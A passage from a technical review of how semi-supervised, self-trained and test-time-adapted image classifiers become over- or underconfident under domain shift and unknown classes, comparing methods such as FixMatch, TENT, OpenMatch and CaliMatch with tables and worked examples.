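*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs and became more so as the images moved further from the training data. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that networks adapted to a new domain are usually still less accurate there than on source images, and that accuracy shrinks by a similar factor at every level of confidence. If the most confident tenth of predictions is 98% right on source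 images and the factor is 0.8, about 78% of that tenth is right in the target domain. *CalibrateMix* (2025) reports that when models trained with the semi-supervised methods FixMatch and FlexMatch were more than 90% confident, they were right less than 65% of the time.

The reply is that unlabelled images can raise accuracy under shift, which narrows the gap from the other side. Both claims can be true of the same network. Suppose a supervised network is 50% accurate on foggy images at an average confidence of 65%, and a semi-supervised one is 58% accurate at 80%. The semi-supervised network makes fewer mistakes, but its overconfidence is 22 percentage points instead of 15. In general,

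$$\text{change in overconfidence}=\text{change in average confidence}-\text{change in accuracy}$$

If each network assigns a single confidence to all images, the two-outcome Brier score is 0.27 for the supervised network and 0.29 for the semi-supervised one. Correcting each confidence to match the network's accuracy would lower the scores to 0.25 and 0.24, so the semi-supervised network would score better. The unlabelled images have improved the predictions, but a user who relies on the uncorrected probabilities is worse off with the semi-supervised network.

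The change in overconfidence also depends on the network's initial confidence, because confidence can't exceed 100%. If average confidence starts at 90%, it can rise by at most 10 points, so any larger gain in accuracy must reduce overconfidence. If it starts at 50%, it can rise by up to 50 points, so overconfidence can grow much more.

### Self-training on the target domain

The most direct evidence concerns arrangement (b), where the unlabelled images come from the target domain. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the calibration of segmentation networks with and without self-training on unlabelled target images. It describes the calibration of these adapted networks as largely unexplored.

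Two of the driving tests adapt a model from synthetic street scenes, labelled at every pixel, to Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs taken in clear weather. The synthetic scenes are either 24,966 images from the video game GTA V or 9,400 images from SYNTHIA. A third test adapts from Cityscapes to ACDC, which shows streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. During self-training, a student network trains on the labelled source images and on hard pseudo-labels that an averaged teacher, like the one in Mean Teacher, assigns to the target pixels.

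The table gives ECE in percent for DACS and DiDA, two of the four self-training methods. Li and colleagues balanced ECE across classes because a few classes fill most of a street scene. The last column shows results for networks trained with true target labels.

| Shift | Method | Source labels only | With self-training | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA V to Cityscapes | DACS | 29.4 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
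| GTA V to Cityscapes | DiDA | 18.1 | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DACS | 36.4 | 27.3 | 9.3 |
| SYNTHIA to Cityscapes | DiDA | 23.6 | 15.5 | 5.9 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DACS | 44.3 | 32.5 | 18.4 |
| Cityscapes to ACDC | DiDA | 25.8 | 17.6 | 8.8 |

Self-training lowered ECE for all four methods on all three shifts, and also lowered the Brier score and negative log-likelihood. Li and colleagues suspected that self-training might worsen calibration through confirmation bias, but their own results suggest the opposite when self-training is compared with a network that never saw the target. Calibration was still far worse than in networks trained with target labels.

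A test on electron microscope images, with rat tissue as the source and human tissue as the target, was less favourable. Self-training lowered ECE from 20.7% to 19.8% with one method and 14.0% with another, and the Brier score also fell. But negative log-likelihood rose from 0.83 to 1.60 and 1.40 respectively. One likely explanation is that the networks made fewer mistakes but gave the true class almost no probability in the remaining ones. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026) attributes confident errors of this kind in medical segmentation to training on hard pseudo-labels.

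Li and colleagues also tested the effect of hard labels directly by training DAFormer, another of the four methods, to adapt from GTA V to Cityscapes with different pseudo-labels. They measured segmentation quality as the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes.

| Pseudo-labels | Overlap (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 68.3 | 12.6 |
| Soft | 61.3 | 8.6 |
| Hard and soft | 68.6 | 10.5 |

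Soft labels produced worse segmentation but better calibration, so confidence probably fell by more than accuracy did. Hard labels therefore seem to inflate confidence under domain shift as well as on source images. Using both kinds reduced ECE without reducing overlap.

The cause of the drop in overlap from 68.3% to 61.3% is disputed. Li and colleagues blame miscalibration, because in their derivation perfectly calibrated soft labels give the same expected loss as hard ones. The derivation works for hard labels drawn at random from the true probabilities, but a pseudo-label always takes the most probable class. A pixel with a 0.6 probability of showing a pedestrian would therefore be labelled "pedestrian" every time instead of 60% of the time. Their experiment is better evidence than the derivation, because overlap recovered to 67.5% when they corrected the soft labels' confidence during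 training.

All these networks were trained on thousands of fully labelled source images. A team with 40 labels would start with a much weaker teacher, whose pseudo-labels could do more harm. The self-training methods also differ from source-only training in other ways, such as blending source and target images in some cases, so the improvement can't be attributed to pseudo-labels alone.

Earlier work on image classification found the opposite effect. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) compared a network trained only on source labels with networks adapted to the target by several methods. It used 12 pairs of styles from Office-Home, which has 65 image classes in four styles (artistic images, clip art, product pictures and photographs). The adapted networks were more accurate but had higher ECE. One network adapted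 from artistic images to clip art was 49.4% accurate with an ECE of 40.2%. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 90%.

Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested don't use pseudo-labels. They train the network to produce similar internal features in both domains, so it can assign high confidence to a clip-art bicycle whose features resemble those of a source class, even if that class is wrong. The result shows that training on unlabelled target images can raise accuracy while worsening calibration, but it isn't a test of self-training. The two studies' networks may also have differed in calibration error before adaptation. Li and colleagues' source-only networks had ECEs of 18% to 44%, so higher accuracy had a lot of room to reduce them.

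Labelled source images can't be used to measure how overconfident an adapted network is in the target domain. *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* found that the calibration methods then in use, all based on source data, relied on overestimates of target accuracy.

### Adapting a trained network at test time

A network can also learn from target images after deployment, without its original training data. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital whose scanner differs from the one that produced the training images. Data-sharing rules may prevent anyone from retraining the network on images from both scanners.

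The best-known test-time adaptation method, TENT, minimises the Shannon entropy of the network's predictions on the incoming images. It changes only the scale and shift values of the network's normalisation layers. Rusak and colleagues describe entropy minimisation as soft pseudo-labelling with a teacher that updates instantly, and note that it makes the network more confident. Test-time adaptation lacks the labelled loss that can counteract a confident mistake in self-training with source images.

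These methods often improve accuracy. Rusak and colleagues found consistent gains across network designs, forms of pretraining and kinds of shift. They got their best results on large datasets with hard pseudo-labels and a loss that tolerates some wrong labels:

$$L=\frac{1-p^{\,r}}{r},\qquad 0<r\le 1$$

where $p$ is the probability of the pseudo-label's class. The gradient for that class's logit is $-p^{\,r}(1-p)$, compared with $-(1-p)$ for cross-entropy. With $r=0.5$, a label with probability 0.25 gets half its usual influence. The gradient is still negative for any $p$ between 0 and 1, so this loss also pushes confidence up.

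*Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) compares its own method, REM, with TENT and two others on ImageNet-C, and reports both accuracy and calibration error (ECE). The table gives its results in percent, with average confidence again taken as accuracy plus ECE.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.2 | 5.3 | 49.5 |
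| TENT | 49.0 | 12.6 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 54.8 | 10.3 | 65.1 |
| ViDA | 56.6 | 14.6 | 71.2 |
| REM | 60.8 | 8.7 | 69.5 |

All four methods made the network more accurate but worse calibrated. TENT raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by about 12. REM raised confidence by 20 points, but it also raised accuracy by nearly 17, so its ECE grew less than TENT's.

Test-time adaptation can keep worsening calibration even when the shift stays the same. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran TENT on a stream of CIFAR-10 images corrupted only by Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily as the network adapted, to about three times its initial value. They also ran a network without adaptation through 15 corruptions in turn. Its ECE fluctuated widely, and the first and last 1,000 images had similar ECEs of about 20% but very different reliability diagrams.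 A temperature fitted at the start of such a stream may be wrong by the end.

Accuracy would not reveal this deterioration in calibration. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found that TENT brought the largest average gain in accuracy. Accuracy didn't collapse over 256 batches of continuous adaptation, and on Gaussian noise it rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the corruption was repeated. These results are reassuring about TENT's predictions, but the test measured only accuracy, and Nam and colleagues saw calibration deteriorate under the same method and corruption.

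Leaving out doubtful images may not solve the problem. *COME* (2024) applied entropy minimisation only to the predictions with the lowest entropy and still concluded that the objective itself was at fault. In its example, adapting to ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial snow led the network to give one class an extremely high probability. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) points to the more basic difficulty that entropy minimisation rewards certainty even on images so corrupted that they are ambiguous.

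### When unlabelled target images raise accuracy

The reply to the overconfidence argument depends on a gain in accuracy, which is not guaranteed. In their 2021 extension of the WILDS benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues compared supervised training with three forms of self-training on natural shifts: FixMatch, Pseudo-Label and Noisy Student. Pseudo-Label is FixMatch without the consistency regularisation. Noisy Student updates its labels the most slowly of the three. It trains a teacher fully on the labelled images, uses the teacher to label the rest, and then trains a student on both sets with heavy distortions.

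The table gives accuracy in percent. The slides come from the tumour task described earlier. The satellite figures are for the region of the world with the lowest accuracy, on images taken later than the training images.

| Training | Slides, source | Slides, target | Satellite, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.6 | 82.0 | 34.8 |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 |
| FixMatch | 91.3 | 71.0 | 32.1 |
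| Noisy Student | 93.2 | 86.7 | 37.8 |

Noisy Student improved accuracy on both datasets, while FixMatch and Pseudo-Label reduced it in the target domain. On the slides, FixMatch was slightly better than supervised training at the source hospitals but 11 points worse at the target hospital, so choosing between them by source accuracy alone would have selected the method that did worse there. The exact size of the difference at the target hospital is uncertain because accuracy varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points for supervised training and 4.9 for FixMatch.

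Sagawa and colleagues suggest that updating pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training may harm generalisation. This is consistent with how early mistakes can reinforce themselves. It can't be the whole explanation, because FixMatch did very well on a different shift, from photographs to sketches in DomainNet.

These scores measure only accuracy, but they show where overconfidence is more likely. FixMatch lost 20 points between the source and target hospitals, compared with about 9 for supervised training. Unless FixMatch's confidence also fell by about 11 points more than that of supervised training, its overconfidence grew more under the shift. Noisy Student lost only 6 or 7 points, so its confidence needed to fall less to match its accuracy loss. Computing ECE for the same trained networks would be a useful follow-up, since the target hospital's test slides already have labels.

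### Shift that appears only at deployment

In arrangement (a), where the unlabelled images come from the source domain, any gain in accuracy under shift has to come from features that happen to work in both domains. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that supervised models became less accurate and less well calibrated as shift increased, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found the same general pattern in 2021 for a wider range of models.

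The 2021 comparison also offers some support for the reply. Within each family of models, ECE rose with classification error across corruptions and datasets, and for some families a simple power law described the relation well:

$$\text{ECE}\approx a\,(\text{classification error})^k$$

In most families, larger models were more accurate and better calibrated under severe corruption. If semi-supervised training lowered the error without changing $a$ and $k$, it would lower ECE too. But $a$ and $k$ differed between families, and training can change them. ResNeXt-WSL, pretrained on billions of social media images with hashtags as labels, tended to be worse calibrated on clean ImageNet than supervised networks of the same accuracy, even after temperature scaling. Hashtags are noisy, like pseudo-labels, but they don't come from the network's own predictions.

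One family in the 2021 comparison, four sizes of the convolutional network EfficientNet, was trained on pseudo-labels using Noisy Student. The labelled images came from ImageNet and the unlabelled ones from JFT, a collection of about 300 million images. This isn't quite arrangement (a), because JFT is a different source of images, but the corruptions in the test were new to the networks.

These networks were strongly underconfident on clean images, the opposite of what the overconfidence argument predicts. Their ECE could fall as corruption increased. For example, a network might be 85% accurate at 75% confidence on clean images, and 65% accurate at 65% confidence under moderate blur. Its calibration appears to improve because its accuracy has fallen to the level of its confidence. Under heavier blur, accuracy might fall to 40% and confidence to 50%, and the network would then be overconfident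 like other networks.

Temperature scaling on clean images removed the Noisy Student networks' initial underconfidence, which had given them their early advantage under shift. Their ECE then rose with the severity of corruption, as it did for all the other families.

The likely cause of the underconfidence is label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the labelled class to all the others. Noisy Student was the only family in the comparison trained with it. The same study tested this explanation by training EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on the severity of corruption. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The Noisy Student result therefore shows that training with pseudo-labels needn't produce an overconfident network,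 but it doesn't isolate the effect of the pseudo-labels. The networks also had about 1.3 million labelled images, far more than is usual in semi-supervised learning.

Sagawa and colleagues studied wildlife photographs, a natural example of a target domain that stays hidden during training. They had 819,120 unlabelled images from extra cameras but none from the target cameras. No method that used the extra images without their true labels beat supervised training, which scored 32.2 on macro F1, a measure that weights all species equally. Noisy Student scored 32.1, FixMatch 31.0 and Pseudo-Label 30.3. Training on the true labels of the extra images raised the score to 44.0, so the images could have helped a great deal, but training on pseudo-labels didn't produce that gain.

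A direct test of arrangement (a) would involve training FixMatch and a supervised network on the same few CIFAR-10 labels, then comparing their accuracy and average confidence at each severity of corruption. Neither the 2021 calibration study nor the WILDS extension made that comparison. The test could also use several source domains and an unseen target, a setting known as semi-supervised domain generalisation. Reporting ECE alone wouldn't be enough, since the Noisy Student networks could score well on corrupted images only because they were underconfident on clean ones.

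## Confidence on images of unknown classes

Fog changes how a pedestrian looks, but a classifier with the classes pedestrian, cyclist and car still has a correct label for the image. It has no correct label for a horse. *CaliMatch* explains that the softmax output for a class is the probability of that class given that the image shows a known class. An image of a horse doesn't meet that condition, so there is no true probability for the output to match.

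One of the two things researchers ask for instead is low confidence, ideally a probability of one third for each class. But a blurred figure that could be any of the three classes should get the same output, so low confidence doesn't show whether an image is ambiguous or belongs to an unknown class.

The other option is a separate score for "none of these". Whether an image shows an unknown class has a right answer, so ordinary calibration applies again, but only for a given share of unknown classes. As with label shift, if 0.80 is the correct score for "unknown" where half the images show unknown classes, the correct score on a road where 5% do is 0.17.

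### How a confidence mask admits unknown classes

Suppose a team collects 1,000 unlabelled street images, of which 700 show a known class (pedestrian, cyclist or car) and 300 show something else, such as a horse or a pram. A confidence threshold of 0.95 admits 560 of the known-class images, 28 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, and 60 of the others, whose pseudo-labels are all wrong. The unknown classes raise the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 5% (28 of 560) to 14% (88 of 620).

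Confirmation bias can then make the network more confident that horses are cyclists, so more horse images pass the threshold. Suppose 150 of the 300 unknown-class images later pass, along with 630 known-class images, 25 of which have wrong labels. The pseudo-labels for known-class images have become slightly more accurate, yet 175 of all 780 pseudo-labels (22%) are now wrong.

*OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) points out that hard pseudo-labels are especially risky for images of unknown classes, because these images have no labelled neighbours. For example, training on labelled cyclists can still correct a network that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, but if horses are an unknown class, there are no labelled horses to correct the same mistake about a horse.

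*Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients from unlabelled images with the direction that true labels would give. Gradients from unknown-class images were mostly at right angles to that direction. Hard images of known classes with wrong pseudo-labels did more direct damage, because their gradients often pointed the opposite way. This suggests that unknown classes may do limited harm to accuracy on known ones. But an update at right angles to the labelled loss's gradient barely changes that loss, so a network could become more confident that horses are cyclists without getting worse at recognising cyclists.

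### From mismatched classes to outlier detectors

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, gave the example of a team that wants to recognise ten people and adds a large collection of unlabelled faces, almost none of which would belong to the ten. To test such mismatches, the researchers trained classifiers for the six animal classes in CIFAR-10 with 400 labels per class. They drew the unlabelled images from four classes and varied how many of the four were animals.

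Oliver and colleagues found that adding mismatched unlabelled images could give a higher error rate than using no unlabelled images. They didn't retune the methods for each mismatch, which might have narrowed the gap, and they measured error rather than confidence.

Later work on this problem is called open-set or "safe" semi-supervised learning. OpenMatch adds an outlier detector to FixMatch, made up of one binary classifier for each known class. The cyclist classifier, for example, learns to separate labelled cyclists from the other labelled classes. If the main classifier labels an image "cyclist" but the cyclist classifier gives it a probability below 0.5, OpenMatch excludes the image from FixMatch's loss. A soft consistency loss also trains the detector to give similar outputs for two crops of the same unlabelled image.

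Saito and colleagues tested OpenMatch on CIFAR-10 with the six animal classes as known, the other four as unknown, and 100 labels per known class. They added the same kind of detector to the other two networks in the table, so the AUROC scores compare detectors of the same kind.

| Training | Error on known classes (%) | AUROC, known against unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 30.5 | 64.7 |
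| FixMatch | 29.8 | 60.4 |
| OpenMatch | 7.1 | 99.7 |

FixMatch barely improved accuracy and made unknown classes harder to detect, as expected from the horse example. But detection improved on ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, where FixMatch raised the AUROC from 80.3% to 88.6%. Saito and colleagues suggest that the unknown classes there were easier to detect from the start.

OpenMatch's large advantage in accuracy has not held up in every later test. Chen and colleagues also split CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes. With 25 labels per class, FixMatch classified 93.5% of known-class images correctly and OpenMatch 64.7%. With five, the figures were 83.7% and 47.3%. Saito and colleagues had used smaller unlabelled batches and shorter training to save computing time, which may have weakened their FixMatch and could explain the reversal.

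Chen and colleagues argue that a detector trained on few labels also rejects difficult images of known classes. In the street example, a detector that removes 80% of the admitted unknown-class images and 10% of the known-class ones cuts the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 14% to 7%. But it also discards 56 known-class images, and a detector trained on very few labels could discard far more.

### How CaliMatch calibrates both outputs

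CaliMatch (ICCV 2025) has a classifier and a detector like OpenMatch's. It calibrates both during training because calibrating them afterwards can't undo what the network has learned from wrong pseudo-labels.

1. **Warm-up.** For the first five epochs, the classifier and detector learn from labelled images, and the detector also learns from the soft consistency loss on unlabelled ones.
2. **Measuring accuracy.** After each epoch, the program groups labelled validation images into 30 bins by confidence and computes the accuracy in each. It does this separately for the classifier and the detector.
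3. **Softening the targets.** Each labelled training image gets a target equal to the accuracy of its bin. Suppose 80% of validation images with confidence above 0.97 are right. A labelled pedestrian with confidence 0.98 then gets a target of 0.80 for pedestrian and 0.10 for each of the other two classes.
4. **Learning the temperatures.** The program divides the classifier's logits by one temperature and the detector's by another. Both start at 1.5, and training adjusts them together with the network's weights so that the scaled outputs approach the softened targets.
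5. **Selecting unlabelled images.** FixMatch's loss uses an image only if it passes two thresholds, one for the classifier's confidence and one for a combined score.

For image $x$, let $p_k$ be the classifier's scaled probability for class $k$, and $q_k$ the detector's. *CaliMatch* admits the image if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)\,q_k(x)>0.5\quad\text{and}\quad\max_k p_k(x)>0.95$$

Suppose the classifier gives an image of a horse the probabilities 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, and the detector gives 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The classifier's confidence passes its threshold, but the combined score is only 0.29, so the image is left out of training. If an overconfident detector gave 0.60 for the first class, the combined score would be 0.58 and the image would be included.

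The CaliMatch paper also offers a proof that better calibration reduces bad selections. If $\eta$ is the calibration error, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two thresholds, its bound on the chance that a selected image is unknown or has a wrong pseudo-label is

$$1-\min(\tau_1,\tau_2)+\eta$$

With the default thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, this bound is at least 0.5, so it allows half the selected images to be bad. The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated on the images it selects, but the calibration losses use only labelled images of known classes.

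### CaliMatch's results

Six of the ten classes were known in SVHN and CIFAR-10, and half the classes were known in CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Unknown classes made up 30% or 60% of the unlabelled images. The known-class test images had no domain shift.

The table gives results with 60% unknown classes. It includes SCOMatch, a 2024 method that treats "unknown" as an extra class. Accuracy and ECE cover known classes only. F1, which combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, measures how well each method detects unknown classes.

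| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 F1 | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 77.0 | 0.121 | – | 60.2 | 0.340 | – |
| FixMatch | 85.5 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 64.7 | 0.257 | 0.486 |
| OpenMatch | 86.2 | 0.115 | 0.881 | 65.7 | 0.256 | 0.696 |
| SCOMatch | 86.8 | 0.109 | 0.503 | 63.8 | 0.276 | 0.385 |
| CaliMatch | 87.6 | 0.029 | 0.883 | 68.6 | 0.025 | 0.687 |

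CaliMatch had much lower calibration error than the other methods here and somewhat higher accuracy, but it detected unknown classes only about as well as OpenMatch. FixMatch has no detector, so its score for "unknown" was one minus its confidence. Its F1 of 0.140 on CIFAR-10 means it flagged fewer than a tenth of the unknown-class images, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as chance.

On ImageNet, CaliMatch reached 63.0% accuracy, 1.2 points above OpenMatch. It also lowered the classifier's ECE from 0.041 to 0.028 and the detector's from 0.121 to 0.070. On TinyImageNet with 60% unknown classes, however, *CaliMatch* reports a higher ECE for its own method (0.233) than for MTC (0.133), although MTC was less accurate.

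The method also needs many labelled validation images to set its targets. The experiments reserved 10% of each training dataset for validation. For CIFAR-10, that is at least 3,000 images, even counting only known classes, which is more than the 2,400 labelled images used for training.

### SCOMatch and the methods of 2026

SCOMatch stores likely unknown-class images in a memory queue and trains on them as labelled examples of an extra class. An image from an unknown class, such as a horse, then has a correct label, "unknown", so ordinary calibration is defined for it. In the CaliMatch experiments, SCOMatch had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30% unknown classes, by 0.05 points, but each training step took about 2.5 times as much computation as CaliMatch's. Chen and colleagues warn that some methods assign difficult known-class images to a single unknown class, which can weaken what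 the network has learned about them.

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, give a more informative answer for images of unknown classes by assigning each image to the most suitable higher-level category. If horses were an unknown class, for example, their method could label a horse "animal". It also includes a mechanism against overconfident pseudo-labels. With 20 labels per class on iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs, the method matched its fully supervised counterpart.

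Chen and colleagues' own method, GGR, leaves the choice of images to an existing method and changes the update. If the gradient from unlabelled images points against the labelled gradient, GGR removes the opposing part. On CIFAR-10 with five labels per class, it raised the known-class accuracy of IOMatch, another open-set method, from 89.9% to 91.9%. However, GGR keeps gradients at right angles to the labelled one, and unknown classes mostly produce such gradients. It may therefore do little to prevent rising confidence in wrong labels for images of those classes.

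Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, use a classifier that collects a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. With $C$ classes and evidence $e_c$ for class $c$, its uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{C}{C+\sum_{c=1}^{C}e_c}$$

With three classes, the uncertainty is 0.1 when there are 27 units of evidence for cyclist, and 1 when there is no evidence for any class. Training always takes the most uncertain 10% of each batch as candidates for unknown classes, regardless of how many unknown-class images the batch contains. It pulls the candidates' internal features towards a central point, away from the known classes.

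Yuan and colleagues tested these methods with 10 or 25 labels per class, an uneven mix of classes in the unlabelled set, and unknown classes from other datasets. With 10 labels per class on CIFAR-10, CaliMatch was 20 points less accurate than their method. On CIFAR-100, the strongest existing method was FixMatch, which has no detector. Their experiments differ from the original CaliMatch experiments in several ways, so it is unclear why CaliMatch did worse in theirs. They compared the methods on accuracy, not calibration error.

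### Is a calibrated detector enough?

CaliMatch's own ablation tests this by calibrating one output at a time. The table gives results for CIFAR-100 with 60% unknown classes.

| Calibrated outputs | Accuracy (%) | Classifier ECE | Detector ECE | Unknown-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (OpenMatch) | 65.7 | 0.256 | 0.338 | 0.696 |
| Detector only | 66.2 | 0.223 | 0.149 | 0.693 |
| Classifier only | 67.0 | 0.033 | 0.320 | 0.709 |
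| Both | 68.6 | 0.025 | 0.114 | 0.687 |

Calibrating only the detector more than halved its ECE but left the classifier badly overconfident and didn't improve detection. Half the test classes are unknown, so a detector that flags every image would have an F1 of 0.667, almost as high as any in the table. On CIFAR-10, however, calibrating only the detector raised F1 from 0.881 to 0.909.

Unknown classes that resemble known ones are a likely reason for the difference. CaliMatch's known classes in CIFAR-100 are the first 50 in alphabetical order, so "maple tree" is known and "oak tree" is unknown. Suppose the maple detector gives a score of 0.90 to 100 labelled images, and 90 of them show maples, so it is perfectly calibrated on those images. If 100 unlabelled images of oaks get the same score, only 90 of the combined 200 images, or 45%, show maples. Labelled images of known classes can't reveal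 this error. Saito and colleagues avoided many such pairs by making related CIFAR-100 classes either all known or all unknown. They acknowledge that OpenMatch can perform poorly on unknown classes that look like known ones.

The CaliMatch experiments don't test the model on classes absent from the unlabelled set, because all their unknown test classes also appear among the unlabelled images. Saito and colleagues ran this test for OpenMatch. On CIFAR-10, OpenMatch's AUROC fell from 99.7% for unknown classes in the unlabelled set to an average of 95.0% for images from four other datasets. That was still above the 91.6% of a supervised network trained with labels for all its known-class images.

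On ImageNet-30, the AUROC fell from 96.3% to 80.8% when the unknown images were flowers, while the supervised network scored 88.2%. Dividing the detector's logits by a temperature would not reverse this drop, because it leaves the order of each class's scores unchanged.

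## Training methods that restrain overconfidence

The margin penalty described earlier restrains overconfidence by acting on the logits, and CaliMatch does so by acting on the labelled targets. Other methods average several predictions, select images by how much the predictions disagree, or soften the targets. Published calibration gains for these semi-supervised methods were mostly measured on source images, so the evidence on domain shift comes from supervised networks.

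### Averaging predictions and selecting by variance

In 2022, Loh and colleagues replaced the network's last layer with a Bayesian one. An ordinary layer has a single value for each weight, while a Bayesian layer has a bell curve for each weight and learns its centre and width. To label an image, the program draws $M$ sets of weights from these curves, averages the $M$ predictions and measures their spread:

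$$\hat q=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}q^{(m)},\qquad \sigma_c^2=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(q_c^{(m)}-\hat q_c\bigr)^2$$

Here $c$ is the class with the highest average probability. The selection rule admits the images with the lowest variance $\sigma_c^2$, whatever their confidence.

Suppose four draws give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97 for one image, and 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.88 for another. Both average 0.97, so both would pass FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. The new rule ranks the first image higher because its variance is lower, at 0.00005 compared with 0.0027. But the rule would also rank an image highly if it got 0.60 on every draw, since its variance would be zero, and even a calibrated network would mislabel 40% of such images.

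After a short warm-up, the rule admitted about 75% of each batch on CIFAR-100 and 95% on CIFAR-10. These shares are fixed in advance, so they would not fall even if every target image in a batch were unreliable. The draws also share every layer except the last. If the earlier layers extract the same features from an unfamiliar bicycle as from a motorbike, all the draws can agree on the wrong class. The method adds only 2% to 5% to the training time.

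The table gives results in percent on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. UDA resembles FixMatch but uses sharpened soft targets. PAWS has no selection rule, so with PAWS the Bayesian layer only averages the internal features. Average confidence is again calculated as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes that every gap between confidence and accuracy is overconfidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
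|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 56.4 | 36.6 | 93.0 |
| FixMatch, Bayesian layer | 59.0 | 33.1 | 92.1 |
| UDA | 44.0 | 49.1 | 93.1 |
| UDA, Bayesian layer | 59.7 | 31.0 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 44.5 | 45.5 | 90.0 |
| PAWS, Bayesian layer | 47.4 | 37.2 | 84.6 |

ECE fell in all three cases, but for FixMatch and UDA most of the drop came from higher accuracy, and the networks remained about as confident as before. Only PAWS became much less confident.

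A higher sharpening temperature may also have contributed to UDA's large improvement. Loh and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.9 when they added the Bayesian layer. At 0.4, sharpening turns the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into a target with a top value of 0.84. At 0.9, the top value is only 0.63. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the Bayesian layer's effect.

For PAWS, Loh and colleagues also tried averaging the whole network's weights over training. With 4,000 labels, a simple running mean raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.5% and lowered ECE from 23.2% to 19.3%. On ImageNet, with labels for 10% of the images, the running mean left ECE at 18.6%, and a moving average that favours recent weights lowered it only to 18.3%. When they added the moving average to FixMatch, it also did worse than the Bayesian layer.

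### Why accuracy and calibration improve together

When Loh and colleagues varied FixMatch's threshold on CIFAR-100 with 4,000 labels, the settings with lower ECE tended to have higher accuracy. They take this as evidence that good calibration helps a network learn. This is plausible, since better-calibrated confidence should let fewer wrong pseudo-labels past the threshold, but the correlation would also appear if calibration had no effect on learning.

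Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall because accuracy rises, even if confidence doesn't change. When a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If a change of threshold raises accuracy from 70% to 75% while average confidence stays at 92%, ECE falls from 22% to 17%. The same can happen when the number of labels changes. With 400, 4,000 and 10,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy was 56.4%, 74.2% and 78.1%, but its average confidence was about 93% each time. Its ECE fell from 36.6% to 14.7% almost entirely because it made fewer mistakes.

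Changing the threshold also changes which images the network trains on, and this could affect accuracy and confidence separately. A cleaner experiment would rescale the confidence the mask uses, without changing any predicted class, and adjust the threshold so the same number of images passed. Rescaling with a single temperature might select nearly the same images as before, so the rescaling would have to differ between images, for example by lowering confidence more for those the network tends to get wrong.

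The course of training gives somewhat better evidence. With 400 labels, FixMatch and UDA learned well at first. Their confidence then kept rising while the pseudo-labels they admitted became less accurate and test accuracy fell. With the Bayesian layer and softer targets, UDA's admitted pseudo-labels kept getting more accurate. This pattern is consistent with confirmation bias, although the softer targets could explain the improvement just as well as the Bayesian layer's averaging.

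### Separating confidence from disagreement

A training method can also measure disagreement between differently trained parts of a network. *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* does this for 3D medical scans with a method called TCSeg. Its network has one encoder, which extracts features from the scan, and two decoders, which each use them to classify every voxel. An averaged teacher copy of the network supplies two more predictions.

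TCSeg computes a voxel's confidence from the average of the four predictions. Its first disagreement score sums the absolute differences between two decoders' probabilities. Its second compares how closely each decoder's features match the typical features of each class. TCSeg takes a pseudo-label from a voxel only if confidence is high and both disagreement scores are low.

If both decoders give a voxel a 0.90 probability of being tumour and 0.10 of being background, its confidence is 0.90 and its disagreement is 0. If they instead give tumour probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81, confidence is still 0.90, but disagreement is 0.36. With a confidence threshold of 0.85 and a disagreement tolerance of 0.10, the voxel can supply a pseudo-label only in the first case.

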